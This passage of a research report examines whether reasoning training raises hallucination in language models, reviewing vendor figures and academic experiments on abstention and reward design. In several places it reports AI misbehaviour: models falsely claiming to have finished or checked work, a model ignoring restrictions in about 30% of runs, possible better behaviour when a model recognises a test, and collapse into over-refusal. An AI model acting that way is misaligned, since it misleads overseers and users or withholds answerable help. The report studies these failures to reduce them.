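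This way of choosing conversations favours newer models. Suppose two models each make a mistake in 10% of ordinary conversations, but their mistakes are unrelated. In a test made up of conversations where the older model went wrong, the older model might go wrong again 60% of the time and the newer one only 10%. The newer model would look six times better, even though the two are equally accurate in ordinary use. Real models share many mistakes, so the bias is probably smaller. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in the card's jailbreak tests, saying that older models score worse partly because attackers designed the prompts to defeat them.

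The percentage that attracted attention came from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. OpenAI also says there that Astra is three times less likely to misstate its own capabilities. Since 12.2 is about three times 4.2, the benchmark probably measures such misstatements rather than mistakes about people or history.

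Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the page to show that OpenAI briefly changed these two numbers. It first published 4.2% and 12.2%, replaced them with 2% and 9.4% within hours, and restored the original figures by the next day. The replacement figures raised Astra's advantage from about threefold to nearly fivefold.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and the test run. Variation of that size is about as large as the 4.2% rate itself. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" of the test and omitted even the number of questions.

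OpenAI now also tests for failures much like those Transluce found in o3. In one test, OpenAI gives models coding tasks chosen because they tend to elicit false reports, such as claims to have finished or checked work. OpenAI found that, at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made false reports about four times as often as Astra.

In another test, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search but has no working search tool. It fails if its final message doesn't mention the problem. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. In a later appendix, after slightly updating the test, the company reported rates of 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of nearly fifty.

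A model might also behave more honestly when it recognises a test. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, Astra's chain of thought contained signs of such recognition in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether this could explain the better behaviour of GPT-6 Sol, a related model, OpenAI left out the tasks with these signs. GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same reduction as with those tasks included. That makes recognition a less likely explanation, although a model could recognise a test without any sign of it in its chain of thought.

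### The GPT-6.1 Terra figures

The largest improvement in recent coverage was for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI released on 26 October 2026. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reported that its factual error rate at low reasoning effort fell from 53.6% to 16.7% on OpenAI's own benchmarks. Blake did not name the benchmarks or the model that scored 53.6%.

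OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, claims "a significant step up" in factuality. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists one hallucination test for GPT-6.1 Terra, the one based on conversations that users had flagged. That test is the most likely source of Blake's figures, and the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, is the most likely baseline.

If so, Blake was wrong to describe 16.7% as a floor for the error rate businesses will see. OpenAI says the flagged conversations are especially prone to hallucination and should produce much higher error rates than ordinary use. The reported fall of more than two-thirds may also overstate the general improvement, because earlier models had failed on these conversations and because Astra had improved most at low reasoning effort.

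Terra made fewer factual errors, but it wasn't more dependable in every way. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, reported that it ignored restrictions to complete a task in nearly 30% of OpenAI's simulated runs.

### Anthropic and Google measure other things

Anthropic's tests put more weight on whether a model notices a problem with the user's request. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, includes a test using prompts with false premises, where a good reply points out the mistake instead of building on it. Mythos Preview did this 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder since its previous cards, so only scores from the same card are comparable.

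Anthropic also checks for what it calls input hallucinations, where a model claims to have a tool it lacks or invents the contents of a missing file. These errors are closer to o3's false claim to have a MacBook than to a wrong answer on SimpleQA. A model could get much better at noticing missing files and still guess when it doesn't know a fact, such as someone's birthday.

When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, it reported 72.1% accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly, because a model can also decline to answer. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever declined on SimpleQA, so it gave a wrong answer to nearly every question it didn't get right. Outside testers have tested many of these models on the same sets of questions, which allows comparisons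 between companies.

### What changed besides reasoning

The main comparisons in OpenAI's reports count quite different things:

| Older and newer model | What the percentage counts | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 | Wrong answers on PersonQA | 16% | 33% |
| o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini | Wrong answers on SimpleQA | 75% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking | Responses with a major error | 8.8% | 5.8% |
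| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Probably false claims about the model's own capabilities | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Probably GPT-5.6 Terra, and GPT-6.1 Terra | Probably errors in conversations that users had flagged | 53.6% | 16.7% |

Four of the five rates fell, which is some evidence, though not strong, against the forecast that hallucination would keep rising as developers scaled up reasoning. Companies choose which tests to publish, and the hallucination section of Astra's system card includes neither PersonQA nor SimpleQA. The trend from o1 to Astra would be much clearer if OpenAI had run both tests again.

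The reports contain even less evidence about cause. Model size alone can make a large difference. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day and attributed o4-mini's worse result on PersonQA to its smaller size. The two models' scores differed by 15 points, nearly as much as the 17-point gap between o1 and o3. If OpenAI also changed the size of its main model between o1 and o3, the change could have hidden part of the effect of reasoning training or exaggerated it.

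Test conditions can also change the result. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 79% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, and in September it reported 75%. The test has more than 4,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the four-point difference, and the model version or the way OpenAI ran the test had probably changed. By comparison, the share of wrong answers rose only seven points from o1 to o3.

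Published rates can also come from models that reasoned for very different lengths of time. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs capability tests at the highest reasoning settings and safety evaluations at the lowest ones available to users, because most use is at those low settings. In the launch table for Astra, OpenAI instead gave each model's best score at any setting.

Developers also change what they reward during training. OpenAI says its work to improve Astra's behaviour ranged from the mix of pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. If the new grading gave credit for admitting uncertainty, Astra could have had far more reasoning training than o3 and still hallucinated less, even if training with the older rewards increases hallucination.

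## Models compared before and after reasoning training

Testing one model before and after reasoning training removes most of the differences that complicate comparisons between products such as o1 and o3. Both versions have the same number of parameters and the same pre-training data, so any difference in their answers must come from the later training or from how researchers ran the test. Researchers need a developer to release both versions, or they must do the training themselves. The evidence therefore comes from open models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

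### Twelve pairs and three training recipes

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on 17,944 questions from the easier TriviaQA. The study left out the source text that TriviaQA supplies with each question, so that the models had to answer from memory.

| Recipe | Models compared | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
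|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-9B and GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base and GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
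| | Qwen2.5-7B and DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-14B and its R1 distillation | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B and its R1 distillation | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B and its R1 distillation | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B and its R1 distillation | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
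| | Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models that had supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did better than their counterparts on both tests. The three trained with reinforcement learning alone all did worse on TriviaQA, and two also did worse on SimpleQA. Three of the ten scores for distilled models rose, but each model's average across the two tests fell by 0.4 to 9.6 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that using both stages generally reduces hallucination and that using either alone tends to increase it.

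But the study measured only accuracy, which also falls when a model abstains or never finishes its answer. In one of the paper's examples, DeepMath-Zero kept repeating an invented line from a television drama and never answered, which lowers its accuracy without giving the user a false answer. MiMo's 30-point fall on TriviaQA could include many such failures.

The four improvements also rest on looser comparisons. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 descend from the same base model, but V3 had its own later training, so it is not an earlier version of R1. Qwen3-32B is a single model tested with its thinking switched off and on, so that comparison measures the effect of thinking, not training. For GLM-4-Z1-9B, the developer hadn't released the base model, so the researchers substituted an older instruction-following one. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with a base model. Its 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA is about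 the size of the standard error and may be due to chance, but its 2.7-point gain on TriviaQA is too large to be explained that way.

No starting model appears in both a pair that improved and a pair that worsened, so differences between the starting models could explain part of the difference in results between recipes. Only Qwen2.5-32B went through two recipes. Its scores fell by 3.8 points on SimpleQA and 5.6 on TriviaQA after reinforcement learning alone, and by 2.3 and 1.1 after distillation, but different developers trained the two versions with different data and objectives. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they only tested released models, and they call for experiments that control the data, the number of updates and the training settings.

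### Repeated mistakes and contradictory answers

Yao and colleagues blame the losses partly on two behaviours. In flaw repetition, a model keeps rewording the same mistaken idea, sometimes until it runs out of space. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the chain of thought. One distilled model, asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning and then answered Fred Hager. (Jelly Roll Morton founded the band, although the paper lists Keppard as correct.)

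They checked the wrong answers from one model of each type:

| Model type | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA | Flaw repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Distillation only | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The two behaviours are more common after the shorter recipes, but most wrong answers involve neither. DeepMath-Zero got about 66% of TriviaQA questions wrong, and at most 19% of those errors involved either behaviour. This is at most about 12% of all questions, so the behaviours could account for at most 12 of the 20 points it lost.

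The shorter recipes also made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured a model's confidence as the share of replies that gave the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B. GLM-4-Z1-32B had a smaller gap than its base model, 0.120 compared with 0.146.

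The paper also claims that the shorter recipes erase information about uncertainty from a model's internal activity. The researchers trained a classifier, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether the model would answer correctly. But nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. One accuracy is 15.5%, even though always predicting the more common outcome would be right at least half the time. The table probably contains the wrong figures, so it can't support the claim.

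Larger changes to a model's parameters didn't consistently lead to more forgetting either. The average difference from the base model's parameters is nearly 300 times as large for GLM-4-Z1-32B as for DeepMath-Zero, yet GLM gained accuracy and DeepMath-Zero lost it.

Some other evidence supports fine-tuning first. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model made it worse at following instructions, and that fine-tuning beforehand prevented this. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on hallucination as debated, because Li and Ng's *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after fine-tuning.

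### Training on mathematics and the loss of abstention

Questions with no valid answer test more directly whether training teaches a model to guess, because any definite answer is unsupported. The right response is to abstain or point out the problem.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four open models, with between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earned 0. They tested the models before and after training on two sets of unanswerable mathematics problems and on SelfAware, which contains unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens are located. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

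After training, every model abstained less often on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Eleven of the twelve abstention rates after training were below 10%. This is good evidence for the theory about guessing, because it compares each model with itself before training, and because abstention also fell on factual questions although the training covered only mathematics.

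Song and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 81% of the unanswerable word problems and 94% of the SelfAware questions, compared with 1% of each after ordinary training. Its accuracy on ordinary mathematics fell by 2 percentage points or less on four of five tests, and by 8 on the fifth, which had only 40 problems. The smallest model barely changed with 10% unanswerable problems and needed about 30% to abstain reliably.

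Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model either to abstain or to stop abstaining, depending on the problems and the reward. The 94% needs some caution, though, because all the answerable questions in the study came from mathematics or related competitions. The retrained model might also have refused factual questions that it could answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of situations, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise or have no known answer, and others leave out necessary information. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog but gives only the dose per kilogram, not the dog's weight. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by taking ordinary problems and deleting everything before the final question.

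AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the instruction-following models they were built from: a distillation of R1 with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, including in mathematics and science, where it had improved accuracy. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it. A small language model judged which replies counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The test also cut off each chain of thought after about 4,000 tokens, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage.

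Both reasoning models had learned from worked examples, without reinforcement learning of their own, so outcome rewards can't have directly caused them to abstain less. They may have learned to answer instead of abstaining by imitating the examples. DeepSeek kept only reasoning examples with correct answers in its fine-tuning data, so the distilled model would have seen far more examples of reaching an answer than of declining to give one.

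Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developer released a version after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and training on preference data, which marks one reply as better than another, raised abstention for most kinds of unanswerable question, though not for those with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, then lowered abstention. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models showed similar patterns. In the related Llama 3.1 models, size made almost no difference to abstention, even at 405 billion parameters, so using a larger base model wouldn't necessarily raise it.

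The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. In *AbstentionBench*, instructions on when to abstain made both kinds of model abstain more often. Reasoning training seems to have changed how the models respond to uncertainty more than their ability to detect it.

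### How models learn their own false statements

Outcome rewards could also increase hallucination by teaching a model false facts. Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then corrects the mistake and gives the right answer. The reward depends only on the answer, but training makes the whole attempt more likely, including the false statement about Arizona.

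Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested this on six open models with between 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. They trained each model on 3,609 questions from TriviaQA and, separately, on 3,609 about stories and articles that the model had studied beforehand. They measured the effect in four steps:

1. During reinforcement learning, the model made eight attempts at each question, and the researchers saved eight copies of it at equal intervals.
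2. They picked an attempt with a correct final answer and used another language model to find a false statement in its chain of thought.
3. They turned the false statement into a multiple-choice question, such as "Where is Mount Everest located?", with the false answer as one of the options.
4. They put the question to the saved copies and compared how often those from before and after the relevant update chose the false answer.

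For a false statement *h*, the score is

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j,h) - a(M_p,h)$$

Here *M*_p is the last saved copy before the update and *M*_T is the final one. The value of *a* is 1 if a copy chooses the false answer and 0 if it doesn't. A positive average means the models chose the false answers more often after training had rewarded the attempts containing them.

On average, recall of these false statements rose by 4.83 percentage points. For false statements from questions the models hadn't trained on, it rose by only 0.17 points. The second figure serves as a control, because training might have made the models more likely to choose false answers in general.

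A second control points more directly to the reward as the cause. Training discourages attempts that end in a wrong answer. When the false statement came from such an attempt, recall stayed about the same or fell in most cases. The researchers also replaced one answer option with "None of the above". The models chose it an average of 7.23 points less often after training had rewarded a false statement, and more often after training had discouraged one.

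On TriviaQA, the models learned false statements that they later retracted almost as strongly as those they did not retract, with an average difference of 0.08 points. The effect was strongest for hard questions, possibly because GRPO gives the most weight to rare successes, even when their reasoning contains false statements.

The effect persisted through a second pass over the training questions. A penalty for drifting from the original model reduced it by only about half a point, and a different reinforcement-learning method gave similar results. The models also produced many false statements that they could learn from. In samples of correct attempts, the language model used to check them flagged between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning as containing a false statement.

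Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the models gave more false answers. Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that chooses a false option in a multiple-choice test might not volunteer it. Although the models learned some of their own mistakes, their average accuracy on new questions rose over two passes of training, by 8.9 points for the stories and 3.2 points for TriviaQA. The risk also depends on developers using factual questions in reinforcement learning, since a model has few chances to make false claims about the world when it reasons about algebra.

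### Training image-reading models on missing pictures

Experiments with models that read images show that training can reward invented premises and still improve reasoning. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026), Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on about 2,100 geometry problems with diagrams. In some runs they replaced every diagram with a blank image or an unrelated one, and in others they removed the written conditions and question. They then tested the models on four benchmarks with the normal images and text.

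| Training | Average accuracy, 3 billion parameters | Average accuracy, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Normal problems | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Unrelated images | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| Text removed | 42.3% | 53.5% |

When the image was blank, a model often had to invent what the diagram showed. Some attempts still reached the right answer, by luck or by reasoning soundly from the text, and earned a reward. For the larger model, training on blank images worked about as well as training on the real diagrams.

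Zhang and colleagues argue that the models mainly learned to reason better, not to repeat invented details. Models trained with missing information did no better than normally trained models when tested with missing information. The study didn't measure how often the models described images falsely, so it can't show whether training increased hallucination. But it shows that higher accuracy after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that a model's reasoning relies more on what is in the image.

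### Recipe and amount of training

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards on problems that all have answers has the clearest harmful effect. It nearly eliminated abstention (declining to answer) in the experiments by Song and colleagues, and the last stage of Tülu 3's training also reduced it, though less completely. Distillation reduced abstention too in the models Kirichenko and colleagues tested, and usually lowered factual accuracy in the comparisons by Yao and colleagues.

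After supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, accuracy rose in the pairs that Yao and colleagues tested, while Tülu 3, which also had fine-tuning first, became less likely to abstain. These seemingly contradictory changes could happen in the same model, as o3's results on PersonQA suggest. To learn whether the two stages together raise the share of wrong answers, researchers would have to count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, which Yao and colleagues did not do.

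Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources available by August 2026 and found none showing that one specified change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability under otherwise matched conditions. Atmakuru and Goyal's later study doesn't show this either, because their models became more accurate on new questions.

There is even less evidence about how the amount of training affects hallucination. Most of these studies compare two versions of a model, which can show a change but not a trend. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) comes closest to measuring this effect. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve tasks with software tools and tested it every 100 steps on requests for which it had no tool or only an irrelevant one. As training continued, the model earned more reward on its tasks but also hallucinated tool use substantially more often. However, this was one small model that was being trained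 to use tools, so it is less surprising that it increasingly called them when it shouldn't have than it would be if it had increasingly invented facts.

Atmakuru and Goyal also found that, over time, their models kept the false statements they had learned early while learning new ones, so longer training could increase the total. In Song and colleagues' experiments, abstention was already close to zero after ordinary training, so it could not fall much further.

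These runs were also tiny by industry standards. Song and colleagues used about 150 GPU-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model, while the largest experiment by Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model of similar size. The before-and-after studies support the claim that some kinds of reasoning training raise hallucination, but none covers a wide enough range of training amounts to show whether the effect keeps growing, levels off or reverses at the scale of commercial models.

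## Experiments that change what reasoning training rewards

Changing only the reward should reduce the extra false answers if the reward causes them. If reasoning itself is the cause, the change should make little difference as long as the model still reasons. A fair test needs three versions of one model: one from before the training, one trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and one trained on the same questions with the new reward. Without the second version, researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the new reward or from practice on factual questions.

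### Li and Ng's diagnosis

Li and Ng (2025) compared six reasoning models with six conventional counterparts in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, the preprint of *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. They report that the reasoning models hallucinated more on all three tests: TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods; HalluQA, which has 450 questions in Chinese; and HaluEval-QA, in which the model has to choose the true answer from two candidates. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers for three of their pairs and for two OpenAI models they tested separately.

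| Conventional and reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an R1 distillation | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an R1 distillation | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Four of the six reasoning models were trained by distillation, so their scores don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. One distilled model scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, where random guessing would score about 50%. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score that low, and many replies probably didn't give a usable choice in the required format. And o1 did better than GPT-4o on every test.

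Li and Ng also examined 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. Most of R1's errors began with a mistake in the middle of its reasoning. The next most common problem was correct reasoning followed by an answer that didn't match it. Li and Ng suspected outcome rewards were responsible and gave three theoretical reasons.

The first is noise. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an attempt changes the model only if it earns a reward. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average update is proportional to *p* and its standard deviation to √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The ratio of noise to signal is therefore

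$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

At *p* = 0.5 the ratio is 1, and at *p* = 0.01 it is about 10. On a hard question, the model usually gets no feedback and occasionally gets a large update. Li and Ng state their theorem in terms of the variance itself, but the variance is largest at *p* = 0.5. Only the variance relative to the average update grows as success becomes rarer.

Their second reason is randomness. A model that rarely succeeds has to keep trying varied answers to find one that earns a reward, so its output must keep some entropy, a measure of randomness. Varied guesses about facts are often false. Their third reason is the false local optimum described earlier, in which a model gets stuck on a confident wrong answer.

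These arguments better explain why learning might stall on hard questions than why a model would become less truthful, because noise would not push a model consistently in one direction. The argument about randomness also fits poorly with Cheng and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning reduced the number of different strategies a model used. None of the three arguments involves abstention, which fell sharply in Song and colleagues' experiments.

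### Checking each step against evidence

Li and Ng's remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation (FSPO), scores the reasoning as well as the answer. A separate model compares each sentence of the chain of thought with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with a remark such as "wait". For a chain of *N* sentences with scores *s*ⱼ, the total reward is

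$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

where *R*_answer is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer after four sentences, two supported, one neutral and one contradicted, earns 1 + 1/4 = 1.25.

FSPO then adjusts the training signal token by token. GRPO normally gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. FSPO reverses the sign for any contradicted sentence in an above-average attempt, and for any supported sentence in a below-average one. If an attempt with an advantage of +1.73 includes the claim that Mount Everest is in Arizona, the tokens in that sentence get −1.73, so training discourages the claim while reinforcing the rest of the attempt. This addresses a problem Atmakuru and Goyal later measured: models learned false statements from attempts that ended in a right answer.

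Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions that require combining several facts, and on about 8,000 mathematics problems, for which they kept the ordinary reward.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
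| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

All three models became better at mathematics and more truthful, so reasoning training can improve both. But some of the gain on HaluEval-QA may come from learning the answer format, so a better comparison is with ordinary GRPO on the same data, which Li and Ng ran for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. FSPO did better than GRPO on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA throughout training. It also did better than a version that added the sentence scores to the total reward without reversing any signs, so the token-level adjustment seems to matter.

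Li and Ng measured little loss in performance from the method, although accuracy on MATH-500 fell when they raised the number of factual questions to 8,000. They didn't count abstentions, so they could have missed over-refusal. They left tests of larger models to future work because of the cost.

An outside comparison in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable to FSPO. It tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of R1. The model answered questions from a supplied passage, so the test measured faithfulness to a source rather than factual memory. The accuracy score measures how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer.

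| Training | Answers faithful to the passage | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| Nie and colleagues' method | 79.8% | 62.3 |

Ordinary GRPO produced more faithful but less accurate final answers than FSPO. Nie and colleagues also found that rewarding only the outcome made the chains of thought less faithful. Their method scores each sentence when the final answer is right. It also cuts off a chain at its first unfaithful sentence and has the model continue from there, which gives training a direct comparison between a bad step and its replacement.

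The need for such a method is clearest in the smallest models. On a set of questions about news articles, 67.4% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were faithful, but 94% of its chains contained at least one unfaithful sentence. To see whether those sentences mattered, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on them, and the small model answered unfaithfully 59% of the time. They kept only the question that produced the most errors out of every five, so the rate across all such questions is probably lower. The passages contained the evidence needed for every answer, so the study didn't test how the reward affects a model when it should abstain.

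### Giving abstention its own score

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, ran the clearest test of whether the reward is responsible for guessing. They trained the same models on the same questions with the same algorithm, GRPO, but used two different rewards. The ordinary one gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The new one had three values:

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

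This is the penalty of 1 discussed earlier, with its threshold of 50% confidence. In the earlier example with one right answer, nine wrong ones and six abstentions, a right-or-wrong reward treated wrong guesses and abstentions alike. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.61. The right answer therefore gets +2.45, each abstention +0.82 and each wrong guess −0.82, so training favours abstaining over guessing wrong. If right answers outnumbered wrong ones, the average would be positive and training would discourage abstention.

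The models were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other benchmarks. The table gives their average results when they had no access to documents. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
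| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |

The ordinary reward had almost exactly the effect that the theory of guessing predicts. For Llama, abstentions quickly disappeared during training. Correct answers rose by about 5 points and wrong answers by about 10, while the share of attempted answers that were wrong hardly changed. The three-way reward cut wrong answers to well below their starting level.

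The models still reasoned under the three-way reward. In a related test with documents, Wei, Yang and colleagues found that the quality score for Llama's reasoning rose from 50.2 to 56.6. Models can also guess without reasoning. When the researchers instead fine-tuned both models to give the reference answers directly, abstention fell to zero and wrong answers rose to 75% for Llama and 79% for Qwen. This suggests that the guessing comes from pressure to answer, which both reasoning training and direct-answer training can create.

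Models trained with this reward got fewer questions right than models trained with the ordinary reward, about 6 fewer per 100 for Llama and 10 fewer for Qwen. Qwen attempted only about 31% of the questions, compared with 84% before training. It declined some questions it could have answered, since the same model trained with the ordinary reward got more right, but most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong.

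The balance between avoiding wrong answers and giving correct ones depends on how much credit abstention earns. On CRAG with documents available, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 reduced Llama's wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but it also reduced its correct answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. An unreliable grader did much more damage. After a simple rule replaced the language model that graded answers, Llama abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. A strict rule can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording, and penalties for correct answers discourage the model from answering at all. The outcome resembles the collapse into refusal that Che and colleagues described.

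### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also let the model guess but reward it for saying how likely the guess is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 after each answer. Its reward was

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right:

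| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A model earns the most reward on average by stating its true chance of being right, *p*. Its average reward is then *p*², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

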